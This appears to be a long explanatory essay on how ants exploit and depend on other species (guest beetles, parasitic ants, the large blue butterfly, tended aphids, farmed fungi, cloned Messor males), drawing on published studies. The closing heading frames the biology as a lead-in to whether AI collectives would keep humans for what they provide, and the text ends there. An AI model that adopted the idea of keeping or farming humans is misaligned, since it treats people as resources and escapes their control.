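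So the beetle could probably switch to a close relative of its host if the nests were near enough, but it may not do so in the wild. In the San Bernardino Mountains, nests of the two ants lie within tens of metres of each other, but Wagner and colleagues found many beetles with the usual host and none with *L. luctuosum*.

The model also suggests a riskier way for a beetle to switch to ants that smell very different. A beetle that has lost most of its wax is chemically insignificant, so it might groom one of these ants just before it dries out. This works only if the ants stop noticing the beetle before the lack of wax kills it, which the researchers have not shown.

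If the beetle switched to another ant species, it would still depend on ants and have to groom them every day or so. The switch would instead benefit its descendants, which could survive the extinction of their original host. It also isn't certain that the beetle could complete its life cycle with another ant, because the experiments followed adults that had grown up with the usual host.

Joseph Parker, who led both studies, says in Caltech's account that host switches are "rare events but ultimately inevitable given sufficient time". The family trees of many dependent species do contain such switches. But the lineages alive today are the ones that switched or whose hosts survived. Those that died out with their only host have left few traces, so switching probably looks more reliable than it is.

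### Gene loss in parasitic ants

*Sceptobius* still has the genes for making its own scent but stops using them. Parasitic ants have lost some of their genes, which is harder to undo.

Schrader, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Relaxed selection underlies genome erosion in socially parasitic ant species*, compared three inquilines with the leafcutter ants they live with. The biggest losses were among the genes for odorant receptors, the proteins that ants use to detect smells:

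| Inquiline | Its odorant receptor genes | Its host's | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Acromyrmex insinuator* | 424 | 456 | 7% |
| *Acromyrmex charruanus* | 429 | 467 | 8% |
| *Pseudoatta argentina* | 263 | 467 | 44% |

*A. insinuator* separated from its host about a million years ago, and the ancestor of the other two from theirs about 2.5 million years ago. *P. argentina* is the most specialised of the three and has no workers.

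The likely cause is relaxed selection. In a free-living ant, a mutation that damages a useful gene tends to disappear because its carriers leave fewer offspring. An inquiline doesn't forage, nurse brood or defend the nest, so it no longer needs many of the genes for these tasks, and damage to them can accumulate. Inquilines also live in small, inbred populations, where even somewhat harmful mutations can spread by chance.

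Schrader and colleagues tested this by dividing the rate of mutations that change a protein by the rate of mutations that leave it the same. This ratio is well below 1 when selection preserves a gene, and moves towards 1 when selection stops acting on it. Across the genome, the inquilines' ratios were closer to 1 than their hosts'. The part of the inquilines' brains that processes smells also appeared smaller than in their hosts, by 12% to 38% relative to the whole brain, but the team scanned only one brain per species and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059).

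Slave-making ants have followed a similar course. *Convergent Loss of Chemoreceptors across Independent Origins of Slave-Making in Ants* (Jongepier, Séguret and colleagues, 2021) covers three species that evolved slave-making independently, including *Temnothorax americanus*, whose enslaved workers kill its pupae. Each species had lost 25–30% of its odorant receptor genes and 44–56% of its taste receptor genes. The researchers suggest that the taste receptors were lost because enslaved workers now do the foraging.

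The three slave-makers had often lost the same smell genes. Jongepier and colleagues sorted the odorant receptor genes into 307 groups of matching genes. All three species had lost genes in 18 of these groups, compared with about 5 expected by chance. This suggests that particular smells stop being useful to slave-makers. The overlap in lost taste receptor genes was about what chance would produce.

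Gene loss probably isn't what first made these ants dependent. *A. insinuator* already relies on its host even though it has only 7% fewer odorant receptor genes. A species without workers could not run a colony even with all of its host's smell genes. Naragon and colleagues similarly suspect that some ant-guest beetles lost their eyes and wings after they were already unable to leave, because they no longer needed them.

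The losses can still make a return less likely, since a line that has lost hundreds of genes has more to regain. But they don't necessarily rule out a new host, since *P. argentina*, which has lost the most, is the only one of the three inquilines known to have added a second host species.

### When the host disappears

*Phengaris arion*, a large blue butterfly, shows how quickly dependence on one host can become a danger. Its caterpillars feed briefly on thyme, then enter the nests of the ant *Myrmica sabuleti* and eat the brood. Unlike *Sceptobius*, the adult can fly away from its hosts, but each new generation has to grow up in their nests.

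The butterfly died out in Britain in 1979, despite great efforts to protect its last colonies. National Geographic's *How research saved the Large Blue butterfly* places the last one on Dartmoor, in south-west England. *Successful conservation of a threatened Maculinea butterfly* (Thomas, Simcox and Clarke, 2009) explains that the caterpillars were more specialised than anyone had realised. Small changes in grazing had allowed similar but unsuitable *Myrmica* species to replace the host ant.

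According to the University of Oxford's *Securing the future of the globally threatened Large Blue butterfly*, *M. sabuleti* required turf shorter than 1.4 centimetres to keep its brood chambers warm enough. The British Ecological Society's *Return of the Large Blue butterfly* describes how the soil cooled as hillsides became overgrown, and the butterfly declined along with the ant. Without *M. sabuleti*, a meadow was useless to the butterfly even if it had thyme and plenty of other red ants.

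Conservationists restored the short turf by grazing and began reintroducing the butterfly in 1983. CORDIS's *How the large blue butterfly was brought back from the brink* reports that by 2008 its colonies were significantly larger than in the 1950s. The number of eggs in Britain rose from 128,000 in 2007 to 272,000 in 2012, according to the University of Oxford.

Grazing affects more than the ants, so the recovery alone doesn't prove that a lack of host ants caused the extinction. Differences between sites are better evidence. A population could last only if at least 68% of the caterpillars' food plants grew within foraging range of *M. sabuleti*. Where all the plants did, the butterflies were about 100 times as dense as in other habitat that looked suitable.

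The butterfly didn't save itself by switching to the other *Myrmica* species, even though they were close relatives of its host and lived in the same meadows. Host switches may be common over millions of years, but this population had only decades to make one.

It has adapted in other ways since its return. On some unusually warm British sites, *M. sabuleti* lives in turf that is too tall for thyme to flower. The butterflies there lay their eggs on marjoram instead, which flowers 10 to 14 days later. They have evolved to emerge later too, but their caterpillars still grow up with the same ant species.

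## Aphids tended for their honeydew

A *Myrmica* colony would almost certainly do better without the caterpillars of the large blue butterfly, but aphids provide ants with honeydew and so rarely need to pass as members of the colony. Most stay on their plants outside the nest, where workers collect the honeydew and guard the aphids.

Fischer (2016) cites an estimate that ants tend about two-thirds of European aphid species and treat the others more like prey. Most of these partnerships are optional for the aphid.

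### The exchange

An aphid drinks plant sap, which contains plenty of sugar but few amino acids. According to *All sugars ain't sweet*, the aphid mainly uses the amino acids and excretes honeydew as a sugary waste. *Feeding Preferences for Sugars and Amino Acids* reports that sugars typically make up more than 98% of honeydew's dry weight. Honeydew suits worker ants, which live mostly on sugar. Queens also need protein to produce eggs, and larvae need it to grow.

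For *Aggressive mimicry coexists with mutualism in an aphid* (2015), Salazar, Fürstenau and colleagues filmed ants collecting honeydew from *Paracletus cimiciformis*, an aphid that lives on grass roots in two forms, one round and one flat. The round form behaves like other tended aphids. When an ant met one, she waved her antennae over it. The aphid kicked with its hind legs, released a droplet and pointed its anus towards her. She then stopped waving, tapped the area with her antennae and drank until the flow stopped. This happened 8 to 28 times per observation period. But in 3 of the 12 encounters, the ants turned aggressive, then killed and ate the aphid.

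Offenberg (2001), in *Balancing between mutualism and exploitation*, lists what aphids and similar insects get in return for their honeydew. Ants drive enemies away from them, carry them to feeding sites, shelter them and look after their young. They also remove dead aphids and shed skins, and by drinking the honeydew they keep the aphids from fouling themselves with it. Some ants take aphids or their eggs into the nest for the winter.

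Producing honeydew for ants can use more of an aphid's resources than getting rid of waste would. Ants are especially attracted to melezitose, a sugar that aphids make themselves. *Using Nutritional Geometry to Explore How Social Insects Navigate Nutritional Landscapes* describes how aphids can adjust their melezitose production when ants are present, which brings more tending but uses energy. Yao and Akimoto (2001), in *Ant attendance changes the sugar composition of the honeydew*, found that the aphid *Tuberculatus quercicola* excreted honeydew faster when ants attended it, and that the honeydew contained a larger share of two other sugars. The attended aphids did worse than unattended ones, and Yao and Akimoto suggest that this was because they excreted sugar they needed for energy.

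### Keeping the ants away

To find out whether aphids benefit overall from ants, researchers use barriers to keep ants off some plants and compare the aphids there with those on plants that ants can reach. The comparison measures the net effect of everything the ants do, including eating some of the aphids.

Anjos, Tena and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of ants on pest control*, combined 52 such studies on 17 crops. They compared the results using Hedges' g, which is roughly

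g = (average with ants − average without ants) / standard deviation

For pests that produce honeydew, g was 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.99. If pest numbers followed a bell curve, the average plant with ants would have more of these pests than about 73% of plants without ants. For other pests, g was −0.52, so ants reduced their numbers. Ants also reduced the pests' natural enemies, as one would expect if ants protect aphids by driving predators away. This last result is less certain because the data showed signs of publication bias until the researchers removed some outliers.

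The figure for honeydew producers also includes an insect that produces no honeydew, the California red scale, which accounts for 84 of the 220 cases. Anjos and colleagues included it because its numbers rise when ants tend other insects on the same plant. It apparently benefits from the protection of the ants that its neighbours attract, so an insect can gain from ants without supplying them with anything. But these cases can't show how much an insect gains from trading honeydew for protection.

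In the laboratory, ants often seem to harm aphids. *Ant Larval Demand Reduces Aphid Colony Growth Rates in an Ant-Aphid Interaction* attributes this to the lack of natural enemies there. Without enemies, aphids still suffer the drawbacks of living with ants but gain little from the ants' protection.

Some of these harms may be temporary. In a laboratory experiment that followed black bean aphids (*Aphis fabae*) for 13 generations, those living with the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, were at first smaller than untended aphids, had smaller embryos and formed lighter colonies. All these differences disappeared within four generations, so a short experiment could make tending look more harmful than it is.

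### How ants stop aphids from leaving

A colony loses its honeydew if its aphids leave. They can walk away, and many species also produce winged young when conditions worsen.

Ants sometimes bite the wings off winged aphids, and older research found that secretions from glands in the ants' jaws suppress wing growth (Yong, 2009, *Ants herd aphids with tranquilisers in their footsteps*).

Tegelaar and Leimar (2014), in *Alate production in an aphid in relation to ant tending*, confirmed that aphids produce fewer winged ("alate") young when ants tend them. They kept black bean aphids with or without *L. niger* for two weeks and exposed some to alarm pheromone, which aphids release when a predator attacks. The pheromone increased the number of winged aphids, while the ants reduced it and had the larger proportional effect.

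The two effects were additive on a log scale, which means that they multiply, so ants reduce the number of winged young by the same proportion whether or not the aphids smell the pheromone. With invented numbers, if the pheromone doubled the number of winged young and ants cut it to a third, aphids exposed to both would produce two-thirds of the usual number.

Tegelaar and Leimar tentatively conclude that ants have "gained the upper hand" in a conflict over whether aphids leave. That is plausible, but guarded aphids may also have less to gain by leaving. To show that the ants are winning a conflict, researchers would need to find that the aphids would have more descendants if they produced more winged young.

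In *Ant semiochemicals limit apterous aphid dispersal* (2007), Oliver, Mashanova and colleagues studied wingless aphids, which can leave only by walking. They filmed aphids for five minutes on filter paper that *L. niger* workers had walked over. Yong reports that these aphids walked about 30% more slowly than aphids on clean paper and took longer to reach the edge of the dish. In another test, the researchers put aphids on a dead leaf, which aphids normally leave in search of food. The aphids left more slowly when ants were present.

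The slower walking might also help explain the lack of wings. Aphids tend to produce winged young when they are crowded and keep bumping into each other. Slower aphids presumably bump into each other less, so footprints alone could reduce the number of winged young somewhat.

Oliver and colleagues offer two explanations for the slower walking. If aphids walk away mainly to escape enemies, the scent of ants may be a sign of safety, and the aphids benefit from staying. But if they walk away to avoid competition or to spread to other plants, the ants may be manipulating them at their expense. In Imperial College London's press release on the study, *Herding aphids* (2007), Tom Oliver allows for both possibilities, while co-author Vincent Jansen says that the aphids "are manipulated to their disadvantage".

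Jansen's claim goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments measured movement, not survival or reproduction. The word "tranquillising" in the press release also suggests a drug, but a third species, which ants don't tend, was unaffected, and a drug that acted on aphids in general should have slowed it too. The result fits better with a response that tended aphids have evolved, although ants could still exploit it. Researchers could test whether they do by counting the descendants of aphids that stay and aphids that leave, with enemies present.

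### When ants eat their aphids

Offenberg tested how the ants' other food affects the way they treat aphids. A laboratory colony of *L. niger*, with a queen and about 500 workers, could reach black bean aphids across a small bridge. For two days at a time, the ants got honey water, dead insects, both or neither. Offenberg filmed the bridge and counted what the returning ants carried, then repeated the series twice with fresh aphids.

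| | Without honey | With honey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returning ants full of honeydew | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Returning ants carrying an aphid | 1.9% | 12.1% |
| Weight of aphids taken per half-hour | 0.144 mg | 1.196 mg |
| Ants on the plants at the end | 125 | 14 |
| Weight of aphids left at the end | 199 mg | 100 mg |

Ants that had honey crossed the bridge in about the same numbers as ants that didn't, but they went to hunt aphids rather than to collect honeydew. If they kept hunting at the filmed rate day and night, they would have taken about 100 milligrams more of aphids in two days than the ants without honey. The weight of aphids left at the end differed by almost exactly that amount, so hunting alone could explain the difference.

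A second nest gave the same result. Its workers took an average of 51 aphids an hour with honey and 12 without it. Two colonies is a small sample, and the aphids had no other enemies, but the effect was large in both.

The dead insects made no significant difference. Offenberg attributes this to ants needing sugar for everything they do, including hunting, and protein mainly to raise more ants. A colony should therefore protect its sugar supply first and eat aphids only when it has sugar to spare.

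The colony's need for protein may still affect how many aphids the ants eat. In an experiment in *Ant Larval Demand*, groups of 20 *L. niger* workers lived with aphids, and some of the groups also had ant larvae to feed. Aphid colonies grew more slowly in the groups with larvae, probably because the workers fed aphids to the larvae. Aphids may be in more danger at times of year when the ants have many young to raise.

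Ants also choose which aphids to eat. Sakata (1995), in *Density‐dependent predation of the ant Lasius niger*, observed *L. niger* with two aphid species on chestnut trees. *Lachnus tropicalis* gave the ants more honeydew for the time they spent than *Myzocallis kuricola* did. When there were more *L. tropicalis* per worker, the ants ate more aphids, mainly *M. kuricola*, apparently because *L. tropicalis* supplied plenty of honeydew.

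Whether an ant tends or eats an aphid depends on the aphid's history as well as its species. In earlier experiments with the same ant and aphids, each worker kept to one aphid species, even if her nestmates tended the other on the same tree. Workers were less likely to eat aphids that their nestmates had tended than other aphids of the same species. They were also less likely to eat aphids that had given their nestmates honeydew.

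Ants may recognise tended aphids by scent. In tests with another aphid, *Rhopalosiphum padi*, *L. niger* workers spent longer examining extracts of tended aphids than of untended ones. The workers can therefore tell the two apart, but the tests don't show that the scent protects the aphid.

These results suggest a rule: an aphid's protection depends on how much honeydew it gives now and on what else the ants can eat. In a simple version, a colony does better to keep an aphid alive when

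h × d × s > m

Here h is the honeydew that the aphid gives per day, d is the number of days it will go on giving it, s is the value of each unit of sugar to the colony, and m is the value of the aphid as meat. With invented numbers:

| Situation | h | d | s | Value alive | Value as meat | Better for the colony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productive aphid, little other sugar | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 4 | Keep it |
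| Aphid gives little honeydew | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Eat it |
| Ants have plenty of other sugar | 1 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | Eat it |
| Colony has many hungry larvae | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 12 | Eat it |

The formula leaves out the honeydew an aphid's young would give and the work of guarding the aphid. Ants can roughly follow it without calculating anything. A worker that hunts when the colony has enough sugar, and spares aphids that have fed her nestmates, would behave much as the formula describes.

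In the wild, ants' alternative source of sugar is often other aphids. *Aphid-infested beans divert ant attendance from the rosy apple aphid* reports that infested beans grown among apple trees drew ants away from an aphid that damages the trees. The apple aphid's honeydew contained more melezitose and raffinose, two sugars that attract ants, so an aphid with attractive honeydew can still lose the ants that guard it.

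Many plants also supply sugar, from nectaries outside their flowers. One hypothesis is that this nectar protects plants by distracting ants from the aphids that feed on them. Offenberg's results fit this hypothesis and suggest that the ants might also start eating the aphids.

### One aphid, two ways to live with ants

Ants care for the flat form of *P. cimiciformis* without it having to keep giving them honeydew. An aphid of either form can give birth to both forms without mating, so a round aphid and a flat one can be genetically identical. Researchers don't know what determines which form develops.

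When an ant touched a flat aphid, the aphid pulled in its legs and lay still. In all 12 filmed encounters, ants carried the aphid into the nest, licked it and put it on a pile of their own larvae. In 3 of the 12, the aphid then pierced a larva with its mouthparts. Salazar and colleagues also looked for ant DNA in 10 flat aphids that had spent 24 hours with larvae. They found it in six, the same six they had seen piercing larvae. Earlier authors had thought that ants fed this aphid mouth to mouth, but Salazar and colleagues never saw this.

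The flat aphid gets this treatment by smelling like an ant larva. Researchers coated dummies with scent extracts from ant larvae, flat aphids or round aphids, and offered the ants eight of each. The ants carried four of the larva-scented dummies and five of the flat-aphid ones into the nest, but none of the round-aphid ones. The aphids came from laboratory cultures that had never met ants, so they must make the scent themselves.

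In longer tests, colonies of the ant *Tetramorium semilaeve* took 67–100% of the flat aphids into their brood chambers and still had them there after five days. Across all the colonies tested, only 16 of 192 round aphids turned up inside the nest, and none of those survived more than 48 hours.

The flat form gave some honeydew when ants first met it but almost none after they adopted it, yet the ants kept caring for it. So its safety seems to depend on its disguise rather than on the honeydew it gives. But the disguise doesn't work in every colony. Most colonies of other *Tetramorium* species adopted few or no flat aphids, even though some of them had hosted the flat form in the wild.

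The flat form may have evolved to survive harsh conditions. National Geographic's *Two-Faced Insect is Both Sheep and Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing* explains that the nest has steady temperatures and shelters the aphids from predators, but it has no plants, so they feed on what is there. Salazar and colleagues think the species' ancestors had only the ordinary exchange with ants.

Flat aphids may do the colony little harm by drinking from its larvae, since queens of some ant species do the same without killing the larvae. Flat aphids can also later give birth to round ones, so the ants may be looking after a future supply of honeydew. Nobody has measured what the colony loses or gains, or which form leaves more descendants.

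### Mutualism, farming or exploitation

Biologists usually call tending a mutualism, meaning that both species benefit. Ivens (2014) describes farming by ants as one in which the farmed species provides food and the ants provide services such as grooming and protection. But natural selection favours partners that take more and give less, so either can evolve into a parasite. The flat form of the aphid *P. cimiciformis* may be an example.

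Most tended aphids in the wild probably do no better without ants, so "exploitation" is probably not the better word. Without ants, they would keep more of their sugar, move more freely and lose no young to the ants, but they would also lose their guards. The exclusion studies suggest that this protection usually outweighs the harms, at least on crops. Where enemies are rare or the ants have plenty of other sugar, aphids can easily be worse off with ants.

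These averages don't mean that every aphid gains. Aphids reproduce for much of the year without mating, so the aphids on a plant are often clones. Suppose 100 cloned aphids live on a plant, and predators would eat 60 of them if there were no ants. With ants, predators eat 10 and the ants eat 20. The clone is better off, with 70 survivors instead of 40, even though the ants have eaten a fifth of it. Natural selection can favour this arrangement because the survivors carry the same genes as the aphids the ants ate.

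"Farming" describes the ants' side well, because they move aphids around, limit their wings and eat some of them. The ants also have more control over the relationship, because a colony that finds other sugar can abandon its aphids or eat them, while a wingless aphid can't go far if the ants attack it.

Over evolutionary time, though, aphid species have gained and lost the habit of living with ants many times, unlike the beetle *Sceptobius*, which seems unable to go back to living without them. Aphids that can't easily escape predators probably have the most to lose from leaving ants. In the genus *Chaitophorus*, for example, species that feed on deeper sap vessels need longer mouthparts, which slow their escape, and these species are more likely to live with ants.

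## Fungi farmed for food

Leafcutter ants and the fungus they grow can't live without each other, whereas most aphids can live without ants, though often less well. Leafcutters make up 52 of the 247 living species of fungus-farming ants.

### How a leafcutter colony grows its crop

Workers cut pieces from fresh leaves and flowers and carry them to underground chambers. There they chew the pieces smaller, mix them with droplets of their own faeces and lay them on the growing part of the garden. They also plant tufts of fungus from older parts of the garden on the new material. As the fungus digests the leaves, the tips of some of its threads swell into nutrient-rich bodies called gongylidia. Workers pick these and feed them to the larvae. Leal-Dutra, Yuen and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Evidence that the domesticated fungus Leucoagaricus gongylophorus recycles its cytoplasmic contents*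 that the fungus makes this food partly out of its own cell contents. Old fungus and tough leaf remains end up on waste heaps.

The droppings fertilise the garden and also help break down fresh leaves. Schiøtt and Boomsma (2021), in *Proteomics reveals synergy between biomass degrading enzymes and inorganic Fenton chemistry*, analysed the faecal fluid of the leafcutter *Acromyrmex echinatior* and found 101 proteins in at least three of the four colonies they sampled. The fungus made 86 of them and the ants made 15. Most are enzymes that break down plant material. The ants swallow the fungal enzymes with the gongylidia but don't digest them, so the enzymes come out intact and begin to act on fresh leaves before any fungus has grown there.

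The fluid also starts a reaction that breaks up tough plant cell walls:

Fe²⁺ + H₂O₂ → Fe³⁺ + OH⁻ + •OH

Some of the fungal enzymes make hydrogen peroxide, which reacts with iron to form hydroxyl radicals. Other components of the fluid return the iron to its original form, so the reaction can continue. Hydroxyl radicals damage nearly any living tissue, but the ants press the chewed leaves into pellets about three millimetres wide, which seem to contain the reaction. The pellets turn black within a few hours, then the ants take them apart and spread the pieces over the garden.

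Workers also weed out foreign fungi, and many carry bacteria on their bodies that produce antifungal substances.

A new colony gets its crop from an old one. The entomologist Ted Schultz, quoted by CNN (Golembiewski, 2024), says a young queen takes "a little bit of her mother's fungus in her mouth" when she leaves to found a nest. In the leafcutter *Atta texana*, 28 of the fungus pellets that queens carry contained an average of 544 clumps each, and each clump could start a new growth. *Monoculture of Leafcutter Ant Gardens* estimates that a pellet holds at least several thousand fungal cells.

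### When farming and domestication began

Ted Schultz also led the most detailed study of how this farming evolved, *The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture* (Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues, 2024). The team compared the DNA of 475 fungi, 288 of them grown by ants, and of 276 ants. They built a family tree for each group and used fossils to date the branches.

The last common ancestor of all living fungus-farming ants lived about 66 million years ago, according to the ants' evolutionary tree. All its known descendants farm, so it presumably did too. The fungus tree is harder to interpret, but two related groups of fungi seem to have become crops separately. If each did so on the earliest branch the data allow, both dates overlap with the ants' date. A stricter way of reconstructing the ancestors suggests that fungi became crops four separate times, and none of those dates overlaps with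 the ants' date. In that case, the ants would have had to start with some other fungus.

An asteroid hit the Earth about 66 million years ago and stopped photosynthesis for months or longer. Fungi flourished on the dead plants. Schultz and colleagues suggest that ants that could find dead material, together with fungi that could digest it, were well placed to survive. This is plausible, but the estimated date for the first farming ants has a margin of about 13 million years either way, which is too wide to link the start of farming to one disaster. Earlier studies gave somewhat more recent dates. *Dry habitats were crucibles of domestication in the evolution of agriculture* put the start of farming between 57 and 61 million years ago, also with wide margins.

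The partnership may have begun in the ants' rubbish. Schultz and colleagues identified a fungus from the debris wall of a nest of *Wasmannia auropunctata*, a non-farming ant closely related to the farming ants. The fungus belongs to one of the two groups that became crops, so the crops' ancestors may also have grown on the ants' refuse and been carried about before any ant tended them. Tomatoes and squashes apparently started in a similar way, on cleared ground and rubbish dumps around human camps.

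Domestication came much later. Schultz and colleagues count a crop as domesticated only if it has changed genetically in ways that benefit the farmer but would harm the crop in its original habitat. Many fungus-farming ants still grow fungi that are undomesticated by this definition, and people have found mushrooms of some of these species, or of very close relatives, growing well away from ants. The fungi that reliably make gongylidia are domesticated. Collectors have found their mushrooms only with ant nests, which is good evidence that these fungi no longer live anywhere else.

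Combining the two trees dates the origin of these domesticated fungi to about 27 million years ago. The climate had cooled sharply some 7 million years earlier, and seasonally dry grassland and savannah had spread in South America. Ants that moved into dry country would have taken their forest fungus with them, to places where it could no longer interbreed with its wild relatives. The evidence for this is mostly the timing. A second group of crops, which grow as yeasts, also arose after the cooling, and the closest living relative of the ants that farm them lives in dry habitats.

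### What each side has lost

In *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis* (2016), Nygaard, Hu and colleagues compared the genes of seven species of farming ant and their crops. Both sides had lost abilities that the partner now makes up for:

| | Ants | Domesticated fungus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost | The ability to make arginine, an amino acid | An enzyme domain for breaking down lignin, the woody part of plants, and many other plant-digesting enzymes |
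| When | Probably when farming began | After domestication |
| What makes up for it | The fungus supplies arginine | The ants bring soft plant material and prepare it |

None of the seven ants has the gene for the last step in making arginine. Broken pieces of the gene for the previous step survive in several species, so that gene probably decayed later. Nygaard and colleagues think the loss may have made farming irreversible. The loss seems a weaker trap than the one that holds the beetle *Sceptobius*, because the ants could also get arginine from insect prey. But no fungus-farming ant is known to have gone back to hunting and gathering, though several other changes could be preventing it.

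The evidence on the fungus comes from comparing a less domesticated crop, the domesticated ones and three free-living fungi. The less domesticated crop had the widest range of plant-digesting enzymes. The domesticated crops had consistently fewer in three of the six enzyme classes. For these crops the researchers relied mainly on active genes, so they may have missed some inactive ones. The loss of the lignin gene is more certain, because the genes that usually surround it are still there in the same order.

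Losing the enzyme probably ended the fungus's ability to live on dead plants by itself. The loss also makes the chemical reaction in the ants' pellets more important, because it opens up cell walls that the fungus can no longer attack with the enzyme.

Leafcutter ants always need a domesticated fungus, but not necessarily the one they have. Nygaard and colleagues date the origin of leafcutters to about 15 million years ago, but the species of fungus that nearly all of them grow is less than 10 million years old. Their ancestors must have grown a different fungus and switched after the two main genera had separated. They got the new crop from other farming ants.

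### How much each side controls the other

The ants determine where the crop grows, what it feeds on and which part of it a young queen takes with her when she leaves the nest. They also limit its sexual reproduction. A fungus like this normally reproduces by making mushrooms, which scatter spores. The ants get nothing from a mushroom, and making one uses material that could have become food for them. With the less domesticated crops, this conflict over reproduction seems to have limited how productive the gardens could become.

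The fungus also has some influence over which rival strains can grow in the nest. In *Mutualistic fungi control crop diversity in fungus-growing ants*, Poulsen and Boomsma (2005) brought fungus from one leafcutter colony into contact with fragments from neighbouring colonies. The fungi actively rejected the foreign fragments, and the rejection was stronger when the two strains differed more genetically.

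They then replaced the living fungus with faecal droplets from the other colony, and the resident fungus rejected these in a similar way. The compounds that cause the rejection evidently pass through the ants undamaged. Ants manure every new patch of garden with their droplets, so the resident strain's compounds act against other strains there before it has grown. Poulsen and Boomsma call this "manurial imprinting" and conclude that it prevents a colony from growing several crops.

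If the compounds come from the ants' food, changing the food should change the droppings. Bot, Rehner and Boomsma (2001) had already found this in *Partial Incompatibility Between Ants and Symbiotic Fungi in Two Sympatric Species*. After they force-fed ants an unfamiliar crop for about a week, the incompatibility between the two disappeared. The ants therefore aren't permanently tied to one strain, but a colony left to itself eats only its own crop and so keeps producing droppings that favour it.

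Each leafcutter nest does seem to contain a single strain of fungus. DNA fingerprinting in two *Atta* species found no mixtures within a nest, apart from small differences that mutation would produce in any long-lived clone. But this would be likely even without the droppings, because a nest normally starts with one queen and one pellet. The rejection matters only when foreign fungus gets in, and it isn't clear that it harms the ants. Poulsen and Currie point out that different strains can fight when they meet, which would presumably reduce the harvest (*Symbiont Interactions in a Tripartite Mutualism*, 2010).

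### Why inheritance aligns their interests

A crop that can't live elsewhere and travels only with young queens has descendants only if its colony does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strain that feeds the ants well gets into two lasting daughter colonies. A selfish strain puts half as much into gongylidia, so its colony raises fewer queens and founds only one. The first strain therefore spreads more. But if the selfish strain could use the resources it saved to make spores and take over three other gardens, it would end up in four gardens and the first strain in two. By suppressing mushrooms, the ants keep the crop closer to the situation where it spreads only through daughter colonies.

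Keeping a single strain has a similar effect. If two strains shared a garden, one that made less food and more new growth could crowd out the other and would be more likely to end up in a queen's pellet. A strain growing alone has no rival strain to crowd out, but new mutants could still compete within it, and a pellet of several thousand cells could pass on more than one of them.

Inheritance doesn't remove every conflict between the ants and their fungus. Only young queens carry the fungus, so food used to raise males doesn't help it leave descendants, even though males pass on the ants' genes. Stable partnerships can also form without inheritance. *Bacterial communities of fungus-growing ant queens are species-specific and suggest vertical transmission* notes that many organisms in reliable partnerships pick up their partners anew from outside.

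### The risk of disease

A garden with one strain has little genetic variety, so a disease that can attack any part of it can probably attack all of it. The usual example is *Escovopsis*, a fungus that lives on the ants' crops. Textbooks describe it as a parasite that can destroy a colony.

Elliot, Montoya and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence in *The fungus Escovopsis (Ascomycota: Hypocreales)* and found this reputation undeserved. Researchers have found *Escovopsis* in 18% to 75% of gardens, depending on the ant species and place, and many of these colonies looked healthy. It also turns up in declining colonies, but it may only be taking advantage of a decline that something else caused.

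Much of the reputation of *Escovopsis* comes from one early experiment, which infected *Atta* colonies only six to eight weeks old, when they are small and fragile. The experiment also couldn't establish that the colonies had been free of *Escovopsis* beforehand, or that the *Escovopsis* found at the end was the strain the researchers had introduced. More recent experiments with several species found little harm, even at extremely high doses.

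Elliot and colleagues conclude that it is at most a mild parasite of the colony as a whole. They still think it does some harm, because it lives off the garden and the ants spend time and energy defending against it. The best measure of harm would be how many young queens go on to found colonies, but nobody can realistically test this on mature *Atta* nests.

It isn't certain what *Escovopsis* eats. It can attack the crop's threads, but Elliot and colleagues knew of no proof that it gets nutrients from the crop, and thought it might live on leftovers. *Deciphering taxon-specific metabolic shifts during pathogenic fungal infection* (2026) supports this idea. In six experimentally infected garden communities, *Escovopsis* used nutrients that the garden's own fungi had released from the leaves.

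Mild infections don't prove that growing a single strain is safe. Constant weeding and antifungal bacteria protect healthy gardens, and the crop itself can slow the parasite's growth. A colony that lost these defences might do much worse. These defences also offer little protection against larger intruders, such as the guest ants that settle in the gardens and eat the fungus.

### An ant that clones another species

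The harvester ant *Messor ibericus* keeps another ant species, *Messor structor*, for its sperm. An ant queen stores sperm after mating. Normally, her fertilised eggs become queens or workers and her unfertilised eggs become males. An *M. ibericus* queen can produce new queens with sperm from her own species, but she needs *M. structor* sperm to produce workers. The two species separated more than 5 million years ago.

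*One mother for two species via obligate cross-species cloning in ants* (Juvé, Lutrat and colleagues, 2025) reports this discovery, based on the DNA of 390 ants from five species. All 164 *M. ibericus* workers were hybrids with an *M. ibericus* mother and an *M. structor* father, even though some came from Sicily, more than a thousand kilometres from the nearest known *M. structor* colony.

The fathers came from the same nests. Of 132 males from 26 *M. ibericus* colonies, 44% were hairy and 56% almost hairless. The researchers sequenced 86 of them and found that all the hairy ones were *M. ibericus* and all the hairless ones were *M. structor*. But the hairless males had *M. ibericus* mitochondria, which come from the mother. To check that queens were laying these males, the researchers isolated 16 queens and tested the eggs they laid over the next 24 hours. About 9% of the eggs contained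 only *M. structor* DNA in the nucleus. One queen followed for 18 months produced two adult *M. structor* males and three of her own species.

These *M. structor* males are clones. All their nuclear DNA comes from the sperm, and the queen's egg supplies the rest of the cell. The egg either has no nuclear DNA of its own or loses it after fertilisation, and Juvé and colleagues don't yet know which.

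Researchers think that *M. ibericus* queens first took sperm from nearby wild *M. structor* males. Some still do, since 20 of the 164 workers had wild fathers. The other 144 had fathers from the cloned line. That line let *M. ibericus* spread to places where wild *M. structor* doesn't live.

Juvé and colleagues call this domestication because *M. ibericus* controls the reproduction of a species it once exploited in the wild. The cloned line also has some features of domesticated animals and plants. It has about a fifth of the genetic diversity of wild *M. structor*, carries more potentially harmful mutations, and looks different. There was no sign of interbreeding between the cloned and wild lines in 45 *M. structor* genomes.

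They don't mean that the ants have bred the males for useful traits. The males' missing hair could be due to chance, to growing up in another species' nest, or to a mismatch between the nucleus and the mitochondria. The case for domestication therefore rests on control and isolation. For fungi, Schultz and colleagues also require genetic changes that benefit the farmer, and the males don't clearly meet that stricter definition.

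The males also benefit, because they have used another species' eggs and care to spread their DNA far beyond the wild range of *M. structor*. Juvé and colleagues write that one could also see them as a perfected kind of parasite. But the queens seem to control when the male eggs develop. A cloned male's daughters are all workers, so his line continues only through the eggs that become more clones.

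## Whether AI collectives would keep humans for what they provide

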